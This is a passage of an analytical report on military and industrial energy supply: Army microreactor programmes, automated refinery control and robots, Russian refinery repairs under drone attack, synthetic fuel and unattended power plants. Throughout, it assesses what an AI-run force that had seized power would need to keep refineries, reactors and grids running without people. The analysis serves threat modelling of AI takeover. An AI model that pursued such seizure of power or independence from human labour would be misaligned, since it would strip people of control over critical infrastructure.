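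Waksman's claim is about power cuts and failed equipment, and the passive designs are a convincing answer to both. The claim doesn't cover a missile that breaks open the reactor or buries the surfaces that shed its heat. Tough fuel should limit how much radioactive material escapes, but even a small release could force everyone nearby to leave.

An enemy would also find a reactor easily by its heat. One design in the American programme produces 75 megawatts of heat to generate 20 megawatts of electricity, so it must continuously release the other 55 megawatts. Diesel generators with the same total output would release a similar amount of heat, but an army can spread them over many positions.

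### Janus, Pele and the Ward 250 flight

The U.S. Army's main programme is called Janus. The Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (26 August 2026) names five companies and five initial sites, all bases in the United States. POWER reports that the companies can receive up to $2.2 billion in total through fiscal year 2031, paid as they reach technical milestones. The companies plan more than 20 reactors. A presidential order requires at least one Army-regulated reactor to be operating on a base by 30 September 2028, and Waksman has said that the five companies "definitely" won't all meet that date.

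The table uses the companies' own claims, mostly from POWER's *The Janus Five*.

| Reactor and company | Base | Electrical output | Time between refuellings | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidos, Radiant | Fort Benning, Georgia | 1 megawatt each, three units | Up to 5 years | 2028 |
| R1, Antares | Fort Bragg, North Carolina | 0.1 to 1 megawatt each, three units | "Years" | 2028 |
| BANR, BWXT | Fort Campbell, Kentucky | 20 megawatts | About 4 years | Early 2030s |
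| GA-TES, General Atomics | Fort Hood, Texas | About 5 megawatts, possibly 20 | Not given | Not given |
| eVinci, Westinghouse | Fort Drum, New York | Up to 5 megawatts in the reference design | 8 years or more | Not given |

These reactors will run alongside the grid and keep a base's most important buildings powered if the grid fails, but every base will still depend on the grid.

Several designs have passed an early test by reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, but a reactor can do that while producing almost no power. Waksman will not count such a demonstration as success, and the 2028 target requires useful electricity.

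Project Pele, an older Pentagon programme, is building a transportable test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. MeriTalk reports that construction should finish in 2027 and that the reactor will stay at the laboratory for experiments and training. BWXT delivered the reactor's fuel in late 2025, and POWER reports that the reactor will not produce power before 2028. Its designers intended the reactor to travel in four 20-foot containers, according to TWZ's *Army To Bring Nuclear Microreactors To Its Bases By 2028*.

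In the most publicised event so far, the Air Force flew Valar Atomics' five-megawatt Ward 250 reactor from California to Utah on 15 February 2026. The reactor held no nuclear fuel, according to Nuclear News' *Ward250 reactor rides cargo to Utah* (2026), World Nuclear News' *US microreactor transported by air*, and the photo caption in Daly's *U.S. military airlifts small nuclear reactor for the first time* (2026). Molinelli's *5 MW advanced micro-reactor transported by air from California to Utah* (2026) reports that the reactor was split across eight pallets and carried on three C-17 transport aircraft.

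The flight showed that the hardware fits into aircraft the Air Force already owns. The reactor was new and had no fuel, so it had nothing radioactive to contain, and the flight was not the sign of safe containment that Airforce Technology (2026) took it to be. The Ward 250 went critical in the summer, according to POWER. Moving it now would be much harder, because used fuel is intensely radioactive. McDowell and colleagues note that a reactor needs time to shut down and cool before it can move, and that the United States has no settled procedure for approving the transport of a reactor with used fuel.

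The programme has advanced since August. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched an initiative requiring every major base to generate its own power by some means, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Janus Program Potential Support For Broader ‘Fortress America’ Energy Push*. On 16 October Army planners and Radiant inspected the preferred site at Fort Benning, which still needs environmental and cultural surveys, according to The Vanguard USA's *Fort Benning surveys site for three Radiant microreactors* (2026).

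The Navy has chosen Radiant's Kaleidos for a weapons station at Crane, Indiana. TechRadar's *The US Navy is turning to a portable nuclear microreactor* reports that Kaleidos has not publicly reached criticality, so there is no public record of it having run. Three services have ordered the reactor, and the first deadline is less than two years away.

### Operators and remote control

Automatic control could cover most of a microreactor's hour-to-hour operation. When a turbine draws more heat, the core cools slightly and its power rises by itself. A computer can move the control rods to start the reactor, stop it and compensate for aging fuel. Some designs may require computer control, since DARPA considers the rapid changes inside small fast reactors too complex for human operators to manage alone.

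DARPA's Fat Cat programme aims to demonstrate fully autonomous control on a working fast reactor. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test* reports that SpaceNukes announced its contract on 21 October 2026, so there are no results yet. Fat Cat builds on KRUSTY, a 2018 test in which a small reactor regulated itself without active control rods. Reactors of that family produce kilowatts, which is much closer to what a frontline company needs than anything in Janus. But KRUSTY used highly enriched uranium, which an army would have to guard like weapons material, and DARPA has space and undersea uses in mind.

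American reactor rules are written for plants with people present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has long required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. In a 2018 document on autonomous control, Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed staffing, licensed operators and the handling of controls among the licensing problems. In 2020, NRC staff still described remote and autonomous operation of microreactors as unresolved policy questions.

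The Army licenses Janus reactors itself, so they do not go through the NRC. That gives the Army more freedom, but its draft rule is written for reactors with a crew. McDowell and colleagues describe supporting programmes that include operator training and qualification and a reliability programme for nuclear personnel. The command structure runs from reactor operators up to senior reactor leaders.

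For Janus, the companies will supply that crew. They will own, operate and maintain the reactors, under the development contract for the first year and then as sellers of electricity to the Army. This works well at a base in Georgia, but in a war zone the Army would depend on civilian technicians who can resign and whose employer might withdraw them.

An AI-run force that had seized power would ignore licensing rules, but it would still inherit reactors that companies had designed and tested with crews. It would have no operating record showing how long one can run before someone has to service a pump, valve or sensor. Refuelling would be even harder. The microreactor company Radiant, for example, plans to refuel its reactors at its own site in Tennessee so that customers never handle fuel. A force using those reactors would have to keep that site and the transport to it working.

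### Whether reactors would end fuel convoys

Forward reactors have strong advantages in theory. Airforce Technology argues that they could power bases for years without fuel deliveries, exposing fewer convoys to attack. One Kaleidos reactor running at full output for five years would produce about 44,000 megawatt-hours. Generating the same amount with 60-kilowatt army generators would take roughly 12 million litres of diesel, or 410 large tanker loads.

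But few forward positions could use that much electricity. A megawatt would supply about 960 frontline companies, spread over hundreds of kilometres. Delivering the reactor's daily output to them would take 120 tonnes of batteries, whereas generators could produce the same electricity from about 6 tonnes of diesel. A reactor therefore reduces the need for fuel convoys only for users beside it or connected to it by cable, such as a large headquarters, a radar site or a few dozen AI servers. Tanks and trucks would need as much diesel as before, unless the reactor also powered a plant making synthetic fuel, a possibility that U.S. Central Command raised in 2019.

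Charging small drones at a central hub is the best military use for a microreactor like Kaleidos. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 attack drones needs 20 megawatt-hours a day, and one Kaleidos produces 24. The batteries have to travel to the front with the drones anyway, so charging them at the hub adds no weight.

Reactor costs are uncertain. Waksman told Breaking Defense (*5 key questions the Army is still working out*, 2026) that the Pentagon regularly pays 40 cents a kilowatt-hour in remote places, and that reactor power at $1 a kilowatt-hour wouldn't work. Radiant's agreement is worth up to $750 million for 15 reactors. Waksman has rightly warned against dividing Janus money by the number of reactors, since the payments subsidise first-of-a-kind development and private investors are supposed to provide most of the funding.

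Near a war, a dollar a kilowatt-hour could still be a good price for the reactor's electricity. The 60-kilowatt generators produce about 3.5 kilowatt-hours a litre, so their electricity costs a dollar a kilowatt-hour once delivered diesel reaches $3.50 a litre, or about $13 a gallon. Armed escorts and destroyed tankers could easily push the price of diesel higher. But the places where the reactor most readily pays for itself are also where an enemy is most likely to hit it.

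Because of the danger of attack, the Army's draft rule restricts the first mobile reactors to support areas in the rear until the Army understands the technology better. McDowell and colleagues list precision weapons, sabotage and the shortage of specialised repair skills in a combat zone among their reasons for the restriction. A destroyed reactor may contaminate the ground so that nobody wants to enter it, whereas a destroyed diesel generator leaves a fuel spill. Contamination might matter less to an automated force, since machines tolerate far more radiation than people do, although strong radiation also damages electronics.

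Fuel supply is the most immediate limit. Waksman expects enough HALEU for the fastest reactors, but says that supplying more than 20 would probably exceed what the country has. NASA and commercial developers want the same material. The Department of Energy plans to spend $2.7 billion over ten years on new enrichment, and it is also diluting highly enriched uranium from existing stocks. A specialised factory then has to turn the enriched uranium into TRISO. An automated force using a microreactor would not need new fuel for several years, but that fuel would be much harder to obtain than diesel.

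The US Army's earlier nuclear power programme, which ended in the 1970s, ran reactors at an ice camp in Greenland and on a barge in Panama, and tested one mounted on a truck. A Navy team ran another, the 1.75-megawatt PM-3A, at McMurdo Station in Antarctica for a decade. It had a hydrogen fire in its first year and closed in 1972 amid worries about cost and corrosion, TechRadar reports. The clean-up involved shipping thousands of tons of contaminated soil and gravel to the United States. Newer fuel and passive cooling should prevent some of these problems, but corrosion would still require routine maintenance, which PM-3A had a resident crew to do.

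### Power by laser

Beamed power would keep the generator away from the position it serves. A laser shines on a receiver lined with solar cells, which turn the light back into electricity. In tests in New Mexico, DARPA (2025) delivered more than 800 watts over 8.6 kilometres for 30 seconds. The best earlier result it lists is 230 watts over 1.7 kilometres for 25 seconds.

An 800-watt beam delivers 6.7 watt-hours in 30 seconds, less than a tenth of the capacity of a Mavic battery. The test campaign transferred a little over a megajoule in total, enough to charge three or four such batteries. If the beam could run for 24 hours, it would deliver 19 kilowatt-hours, close to the daily needs of a frontline company.

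Sending power by laser would use a great deal of energy at the transmitting end. DARPA measured an efficiency of just over 20% from laser light to electricity at shorter distances, and efficiency over the full 8.6 kilometres was probably lower. At 20%, delivering 800 watts would take 10 kilowatts if the laser turns 40% of its electricity into light. Over a day, the 60-kilowatt generator would burn about 68 litres of diesel to deliver 19 kilowatt-hours. The small army generator could make the same electricity at the position with 8 litres.

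Delivering fuel to the rear is safer, so the trade-off might sometimes be worthwhile. But the beam needs a clear line of sight, so fog, smoke or a hill would interrupt it. Many attack drones can also fly further than 8.6 kilometres, so they could still reach the transmitter and its generator.

Laser power may suit drones in flight better than positions on the ground. A hovering Mavic draws about 120 watts, far less than DARPA's test delivered, and a drone powered by laser would not have to land for a fresh battery. However, the receiver in the test stood on the ground, while a drone would have to carry one as the laser tracked it. The next phase of the programme will test vertical beams, which travel through less of the dense lower atmosphere, and relays that pass the light onward.

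## Producing refined fuel without people

Solar panels, reactors and lasers can replace some of the diesel that generators burn at the front, but a force that keeps tanks and trucks still needs a refinery or a stock of refined fuel. Software already does part of the control-room work at refineries. Companies have automated much less of the work outside, where people inspect and repair the equipment and, every few years, take much of it apart.

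### From the well to the depot

Crude oil comes out of the well mixed with gas and salty water. Equipment near the well separates the three, and the oil goes to a refinery. There, a desalter washes out the remaining salt and a furnace heats the oil to around 350 °C. The hot oil enters a distillation column, a tall vessel that is hottest at the bottom. The lightest molecules rise to the top as vapour, the heaviest stay at the bottom, and the diesel fraction condenses partway up.

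This raw diesel usually contains too much sulphur, so another unit removes the sulphur by passing the diesel over a catalyst with high-pressure hydrogen. Other units crack the heavy leftovers into more petrol and diesel. The refinery then blends several streams, adds chemicals (for example, to stop the diesel turning waxy in the cold) and tests each batch in a laboratory. It stores the finished fuel in a tank until it is delivered to a depot.

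Refineries turn most of their crude into products other than diesel. Gazprom Neft's Moscow refinery processed 11.6 million tonnes of oil in 2024 and made 3.2 million tonnes of diesel, or about 3.6 tonnes of crude for each tonne of diesel, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026). An automated refinery would have to use, ship or store its other products, and it would have to stop if its storage tanks filled up.

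The table lists typical work at each stage.

| Stage | Control room | Rounds on site | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Watching flow and pressure at many wells | Looking for leaks, topping up chemicals | Pulling worn pumps out of wells |
| Pipeline | Starting and stopping pumps | Patrolling the route | Digging up and welding pipe |
| Distillation | Adjusting heat and flows | Listening to pumps, taking samples | Replacing seals, cleaning heat exchangers |
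| Further processing | Controlling pressure and hydrogen | Checking for gas leaks | Replacing catalyst, overhauling compressors |
| Blending | Choosing the recipe | Taking samples to the laboratory | Recalibrating instruments |
| Storage | Tracking tank levels | Draining water from tanks | Cleaning tanks, patching their floors |

Control-room work is the easiest to automate, because the readings already arrive electronically and the main valves respond to electronic commands. Many wells and pipeline pumping stations have no resident staff today, but they still depend on a technician who drives out every few days and a repair crew that comes when something breaks.

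### What AI controls now

Refineries have used automatic controllers for decades. A conventional controller holds one temperature or flow at a target that a human operator chooses. The operator also steps in when many things change at once, such as when the refinery switches to a different crude. AI control systems are designed to take over this work from the operator.

The best-known case is a crude distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS, a large Japanese oil company. ENEOS and the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks put the unit under continuous AI control in January 2024. The unit has as many as 930 sensors, and the AI tracks 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to ENEOS (2024). The company reports that the system keeps the unit steady when the type of crude oil changes, and runs it more stably and efficiently than people did.

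A year earlier, the same partners had begun running a unit that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber (ENEOS, 2023). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says both systems are in regular operation and cites a shortage of experienced operators as the motive.

ENEOS doesn't claim that the AI walks the site, takes samples or repairs anything. The thirteen valves are a small part of a crude unit, which typically has hundreds more that people turn by hand, mostly for start-ups, shutdowns and repairs.

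Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tested its AI on a distillation column at a chemical plant. Experienced staff had been adjusting the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't do it. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. After the plant stopped for scheduled maintenance, the test resumed and continued for almost a year. The outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over that time, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control.

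People also modified the plant during the maintenance stop, and the same AI model still worked afterwards, which is a good result for the software. But the column's long run came just after a crew had serviced it.

Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco have since put several AI agents in control of part of a gas plant at Fadhili. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports far fewer manual interventions and 10–15% lower steam use. The engineers kept the plant's interlocks, which automatically shut equipment down when a reading passes a safe limit. Interlocks make a plant safer, but with nobody there to restart it, one faulty sensor could end production.

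In June 2026 the American company Honeywell demonstrated an AI control-room system at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a proof of concept, although Honeywell's Jim Masso said the system "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The site's owner plans more demonstrations before deciding where else to use it. In several pilots the system predicted trouble 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*.

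A related Honeywell assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has forecast five possible incidents, on average 12 minutes ahead. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the assistant is meant to support operators, not replace them. Software can respond to a warning by closing a motorised valve, but somebody has to be on site if a pump needs to be inspected.

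The number of alarms at a refinery gives some idea of how much judgement its operators use. The Petromidia refinery in Romania cut its alarms from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. Two million a month is about 46 a minute, while an industry guideline recommends at most one every ten minutes for each operator. The staff must have been ignoring nearly all of them. An AI could read every alarm, but it would also have to identify the ones to ignore.

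In other recent projects, AI only advises people. In October 2026 Honeywell announced an AI platform for Nigeria's Dangote refinery that will help engineers find bottlenecks and investigate faults, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* reports that Aramco uses another system to plan production across its refineries. None of these companies claims to run a whole refinery without operators.

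### Robots on the site

Robots already do some of the inspection rounds. Four-legged and wheeled robots can read gauges, take infrared pictures and detect gas. Magnetic crawlers climb tanks and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound, and small drones in protective cages fly inside vessels. Robots can also wash storage tanks and clean heat exchanger tubes with high-pressure water.

People usually empty the tank, open the hatch, carry the robot in, connect its hoses and decide what to do about a thin patch of steel. Robots for these sites must also be designed so they can't ignite leaking vapour, which makes them heavier and more expensive.

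Repairs are much further from automation. Replacing a pump's seal means isolating the pump, draining it, unbolting it from its pipes, taking it apart and realigning it to within a fraction of a millimetre. Robots don't yet do this routinely in working refineries. ENEOS wants AI maintenance systems at nine Japanese refineries by fiscal year 2026 (ENEOS, 2026), but when software predicts that a bearing will fail, workers still have to replace it.

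Designers could make the robots' work easier by building new refineries with motors on every valve, more spare pumps, and machines on standard frames that a robot could replace as a unit. Much of this is possible with existing technology, but converting an old refinery would mean shutting it down and rebuilding much of its pipework, which would take a large human workforce.

### Why refineries need turnarounds

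Even a well-kept refinery has to shut down its units periodically. Carbon builds up inside furnace tubes, dirt clogs heat exchangers, catalysts become less effective and corrosion thins the steel. Some of this damage is visible only from inside. Refiners therefore schedule a shutdown, called a turnaround, typically every three to six years so that workers can open, inspect and repair a unit.

The job needs boilermakers, pipefitters, welders, scaffolders, crane operators, electricians, instrument technicians and inspectors. The refinery's own staff are far too few. A refinery typically brings in 1,500 to 3,000 contract workers, according to Jim Lefler, a safety consultant interviewed in *Safety consultant Lefler* (Lawson, 2004). Lefler's company usually stays for four to eight weeks.

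That interview is old, but a turnaround at Irving Oil's refinery in Saint John, Canada, was on a similar scale. Digital Refining's *Irving Oil refinery begins $60M turnaround* reports 1,700 extra tradespeople, about 2,000 workers in all, and a million working hours over six weeks. The work went on around the clock. The hours average about 12 a day per worker, seven days a week, though the million may also include preparation.

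Some of this labour exists only to protect other workers. On one Californian job with 3,000 contractors, about 70 of Lefler's staff watched for fires and monitored people entering enclosed vessels. On another, a supervisor found that someone had connected a ventilation fan to a nitrogen line instead of an air line, which could have suffocated everyone inside. An automated crew wouldn't need breathable air and could skip many of these precautions, but it would still have to do the unbolting, lifting, cutting and welding.

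Unexpected repairs may be the hardest part to automate, because crews often discover damage only after they open a vessel. Digital Refining's *Benchmarking and optimising maintenance for turnarounds* reports that, across a database of more than 1,350 turnarounds at refineries and other plants, the amount of work grows by an average of 19% after managers have finalized the plan. More than two-thirds of turnarounds either exceed their planned cost and schedule by 10% or suffer an unplanned shutdown after the restart. Robots that could only repeat a fixed sequence couldn't do this unplanned work, so the force would need machines with something like a tradesperson's general skill.

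The size of the workforce would be a smaller problem if such robots existed. Irving's manager equated the million hours with 480 full-time jobs for a year, or 120 if the hours are averaged over four years. A fleet of robots could travel between eight refineries, spending six weeks at each, and be busy for most of the year. A force with only one refinery would need as many robots but have little for them to do afterwards.

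### How long a refinery would run without maintenance

If everyone left a conventional refinery, it would probably shut down within hours or a few days. Its controllers would hold their last targets, but somebody has to direct the fuel into a new tank when one fills up, and respond when the crude changes or a pump stops. Nobody has tried running a large refinery without maintenance, so any figure for how long it would run is an estimate.

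It would last longer if software did all the control-room work and could operate every important valve. The limit would then be wear. Suppose the refinery has 300 essential pumps, each with an installed spare, and a running pump lasts 60 months on average between failures. Suppose also that one spare in 20 doesn't start when the refinery needs it. After t months without repairs, the expected number of pairs that have failed is roughly

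300 × [0.05 × t/60 + ½ × (t/60)²]

The first term counts pumps whose spare didn't start, and the second counts pairs in which both pumps wore out, one after the other. The chance of losing at least one pair is about 25% within one month, 49% within two and 95% within six.

Losing a pair would usually stop or slow one unit rather than the whole refinery. But the calculation leaves out leaks, clogged filters, drifting sensors and large compressors, which often have no spare. A reasonable guess is that a large refinery would keep most of its output for a few weeks to three months, then lose its units one by one.

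If robots could also do the rounds and the small repairs, a refinery could run until its next turnaround. With turnarounds every four years, that would be two years away on average when the people leave. The refinery could perhaps run a year longer, but with lower output and a higher risk of fire.

| What machines can do | Estimated running time |
|---|---|
| Conventional automatic control only | Hours to a few days |
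| All control-room work | A few weeks to three months |
| Control, rounds and small repairs | About one to four years |
| All of these and turnarounds | Decades, if spare parts keep coming |

A short war might end before any limit after the first mattered, especially if the force had filled its storage tanks. These times assume that nobody attacks the refinery.

### Repairing Russian refineries during the war

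Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian refineries in 2025 and 2026 are the best recent evidence on repair. Russia no longer publishes refining data, so most of the numbers come from anonymous industry sources and outside analysts.

Russia began with much more refining capacity than it needed. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, puts its capacity at 327 million tonnes of oil a year. Russia refined up to 270 million tonnes and used about 120 million tonnes of the products at home. It made almost twice as much diesel as it needed, but only 16% more petrol. The 38% in the title is the combined capacity of every refinery that Ukraine attacked in August and September 2025. Russia would have lost that much only if all of them had shut down completely at the same time.

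Business Day's *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (2025) reports that attacks and planned maintenance together took 20% of Russian refining capacity offline at the peak that autumn. Refining fell only 6% from a year earlier, because refineries started up idle units and repaired damaged ones.

The strikes had more effect in 2026. In *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks*, Vakulenko (2026) counts 26 refinery attacks in April and May, as many as in August and September 2025, but this time refining fell by up to 13%. By mid-November, refining was 45% below its late-October level, and the attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries, according to MarineLink's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*.

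| Period | Fall in refining | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 6% | A year earlier |
| April–May 2026 | Up to 13% | End of March 2026 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 45% | Late October 2026 |

The last figure is measured from an unusually high starting point. Ukrainian strikes had eased for about two weeks in October, and by the end of the month Russia was refining more than 700,000 tonnes a day. MarineLink's figures imply an average of roughly 550,000 tonnes a day for September and October together. Russian refineries therefore recovered a great deal of output within weeks once the attacks eased.

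Individual refineries have taken very different times to recover. Drones hit the Volgograd refinery on 13 and 14 August 2025, and it was back in full operation by 25 August. Kirishi, in the north-west, stopped in March, May and August 2026, according to Vesti.az's *Российская нефтепереработка ушла на ремонт*, so its crews must have restarted it at least twice. Aris (2026) reports in *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* that analysts were describing this cycle as routine by July 2026.

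After strikes on the Moscow refinery in June 2026, an industry source said that repairs would take at least half a year. The refinery restarted within about three months, but another attack stopped it on 20 September, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Gazpromneft Moscow refinery (Kapotnya)* (2026). Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND estimated that the Moscow refinery was running at 70% of capacity by mid-November and that the refinery at Tuapse had been out of action since May, according to Antena 3's *Principalele trei rafinării care aprovizionează Moscova și-au oprit activitatea* (2026).

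Ukraine's defence ministry estimates that the more complex refinery units take six to eight months to repair, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026). The ministry has an interest in making the damage look lasting. The Moscow refinery's early restart suggests that such estimates can be too long, although a refinery can restart without all its units working.

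Imported parts account for some of the delay. Business Day reports that Western companies helped upgrade most of Russia's refineries over the past 30 years, and that sanctions now make spare parts from those companies hard to get. Russian firms say they have found ways to make the equipment themselves or buy it from China, but Vakulenko expected the need for imports to lengthen repairs in 2026. An automated force without foreign suppliers would need its own foundries, machine shops and catalyst plants, or a very large store of spares.

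A restarted refinery may also be weaker than before. Vakulenko warns that repeated heating and cooling strains the equipment and that emergency repairs reduce its strength. He adds that no outsider knows how close some refineries are to failing. Russia has also postponed maintenance to keep fuel flowing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drone attacks slash Russian petrol production by 24%* (2026). This delay leaves more worn equipment to deal with in a later maintenance shutdown.

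Trade filled more than three-quarters of the remaining gap. Russia made 2.5 million tonnes of petrol in November 2026, while domestic demand for the month is usually no more than 3.1 million. It imported about 370,000 tonnes of fuel by sea, mostly petrol, and perhaps 130,000 tonnes of petrol from Belarus. A force with no human trading partners would have to store that fuel in advance or do without it.

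The campaign shows that people can keep a damaged refining industry going through months of attacks. Germany used as many as 350,000 men for similar repairs in 1944. Robots that could handle a planned turnaround might still struggle with these repairs, because each attack leaves different damage and no time to plan. The campaign doesn't show that refinery strikes can stop an army. Drivers faced limits at filling stations, but the Russian army probably has first claim on fuel, and Russia started with far more spare diesel than petrol.

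### Small, simple refineries

An army needs much less fuel than a country. In the U.S. Army's planning scenario for Iraq, a brigade uses 6,850 gallons of fuel a day, or about 163 barrels. A simple refinery that processes 5,000 barrels of crude a day and turns a quarter of it into diesel would make 1,250 barrels a day, enough for seven such brigades if all their vehicles could burn it. Manufacturers already sell refineries of this size in factory-built sections.

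Such a plant might have only a desalter, a furnace, a distillation column and some tanks. If it has 20 essential pairs of pumps instead of 300, the earlier formula gives about 13 months before the chance of losing a pair reaches one half, compared with two months for the large refinery. Turnarounds would also be far smaller. Ten small plants would be harder to disable than one big one, and the force could carry a complete spare set of machinery.

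The fuel would be worse because, without further processing, diesel keeps most of its sulphur, which wears engines and ruins modern exhaust filters. Older military engines can often tolerate it. Three-quarters of the crude would become other products, and the plant could burn only some of them for its own heat and power. The plant would also need an oilfield or a crude pipeline nearby. These are serious drawbacks for a company selling petrol, but an automated force might accept them to avoid maintaining a large refinery.

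### Synthetic fuel from electricity

Synthetic fuel removes the need for crude oil. A plant uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then reacts the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen. A second reactor turns this mixture into synthetic crude, and a third stage cracks and reshapes the crude into petrol, diesel and jet fuel. ENEOS planned to develop this process first in a plant making one barrel a day, then in a pilot plant making 300 barrels a day at a refinery. The larger plant's output would supply nearly two brigades if all of it were usable as vehicle fuel.

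The process wastes a lot of electricity. Making the hydrogen might lose 30% of the energy, and capturing carbon dioxide and the later steps lose more. A fairly typical estimate is that 45% of the electricity ends up in the fuel. At that rate, a litre of diesel with 10.6 kilowatt-hours of heat takes about 24 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make. Burning that litre in the small army generator gives back 2.4 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of the original electricity. Using synthetic diesel to charge drones would therefore make sense only where no other source of power could reach them.

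Making fuel from electricity makes more sense for tanks and aircraft, but producing one brigade's daily fuel would take about 620 megawatt-hours, or 26 megawatts around the clock. That is more than the largest reactor in the U.S. Army's Janus programme is supposed to produce. A one-megawatt reactor could power the production of only about 1,000 litres of fuel a day.

Making synthetic fuel doesn't save much labour either. A synthetic fuel plant replaces an oil well and a distillation column with electrolysers, carbon capture equipment and several catalytic reactors, all of which need maintenance. A force with access to crude would probably find a simple refinery easier to run.

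### Electric vehicles

Electric vehicles need no refinery, and they use energy much more efficiently than diesel vehicles. The diesel truck in the earlier water-delivery example burns 0.4 litres per kilometre. Making that much synthetic diesel would take more than 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilometre driven. A comparable electric truck might use 1.4 kilowatt-hours per kilometre from its battery, or about 1.6 including charging losses. Electric motors also have fewer parts to service than diesel engines.

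The difficulty is the weight of the battery. At 1.4 kilowatt-hours per kilometre and 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a truck needs 3.5 tonnes of battery to drive 500 kilometres. That is acceptable for a large truck with regular access to a charger. But an Abrams tank carries 20,000 kilowatt-hours of energy in its fuel. If a quarter of that reaches the tracks, a battery supplying the same energy would weigh 25 tonnes, and charging it in an hour would take 5 megawatts.

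Small ground robots already run on batteries, and trucks on short routes in the rear could too. Each vehicle that switches to batteries reduces the diesel the force has to make, so the tanks, aircraft and long-distance trucks that still need fuel could rely on a few simple refineries or a stockpile. The electric vehicles would rely on the grid.

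## Running power plants, grids and military bases without people

The power plants that would charge a force's electric vehicles run with small crews, and the grid's control rooms need even fewer people. Most of the labour goes into repairs and manufacturing replacement equipment.

### How long a power plant would run alone

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the U.S. Department of Energy, estimates how many people work on site at a typical American power plant. The nuclear figure comes from employment data for existing plants. The figures for other types of plant come mostly from models based on interviews with industry experts.

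The running times in the table are guesses, because nobody has tested how long a working grid runs unattended. Most come from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, Una's reply to a reader of the American question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. The question was a joke, but Una had spent many months in power plant control rooms and consulted nuclear operators and gas experts. The column is probably about twenty years old, since it puts coal's share of U.S. electricity at half. It gives no times for wind or solar, so those two entries are even rougher. They also assume that the rest of the grid stays up.

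| Plant | On-site staff per megawatt | Remote operation | Fuel deliveries | Unattended running time (all guesses) | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.14 (modelled) | Rare | About 6,000 tonnes a day for a 1,000-megawatt plant | 12–18 hours | Empty bunkers or an unanswered alarm |
| Gas | 0.04 (modelled) | Common for small turbines | Continuous, by pipeline | 1–3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
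| Large nuclear | 0.54 (measured) | No | About 20 tonnes a year for 1,000 megawatts, loaded every 12–24 months | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator, or loss of the grid |
| Hydro | 0.03 (modelled) | Normal | None | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |
| Wind | 0.05 (modelled) | Normal | None | Weeks to months | Faults that stop turbines one by one |
| Solar | 0.02 (modelled) | Normal | None | Months | Inverter faults, or loss of the grid |

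Without people, a coal plant would stop sooner than other plants because workers have to keep supplying it with fuel. They use bulldozers to push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply. Output may start to fall after two to four hours. Every one to three hours, the control room also receives an alarm that needs a response. National Geographic similarly predicts that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply. Driverless bulldozers and better software could remove both limits, allowing the plant to run until it had burned the pile, which typically lasts 45 to 60 days.

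Only the gas estimate is supported by any observation. Una worked at a plant whose simple gas turbines ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, with operators only lowering the output at night and raising it in the morning. The plant had a working pipeline throughout, but an abandoned plant might not.

A large nuclear plant holds more than a year of fuel, but according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, it relies on the grid to power its cooling system after the reactor shuts down, with on-site generators as a backup. Plants commonly store about a week of diesel for those generators. If the grid stayed down and nobody delivered more diesel, the nuclear fuel could overheat and contaminate the site, as happened at Fukushima in 2011. An automated force would have to run such plants properly or shut them down well in advance.

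The total workforce is small, at about 123,000 on-site workers for 1,300 gigawatts of U.S. capacity. This estimate comes from multiplying the staffing figures by the capacity in the American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026). Nuclear plants employ nearly half of the workers but have only 8% of the capacity. The estimate is plausible, since EPA (2023), the U.S. environmental regulator, cites a similar 2017 census figure of 138,647 employees in electricity generation.

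Many more people support the plants from outside. EPA divides all the jobs in each branch of the industry according to its costs, which gives about 0.35 operation and maintenance jobs per megawatt for coal, 0.29 for solar, 0.21 for wind and 0.18 for the more efficient type of gas plant. EPA's published table appears to swap the hydro and geothermal figures. Recalculating from EPA's inputs gives 0.85 for hydro. A 100-megawatt dam with three people on site would therefore account for about 85 jobs in all, though some may have little to do with keeping it running.

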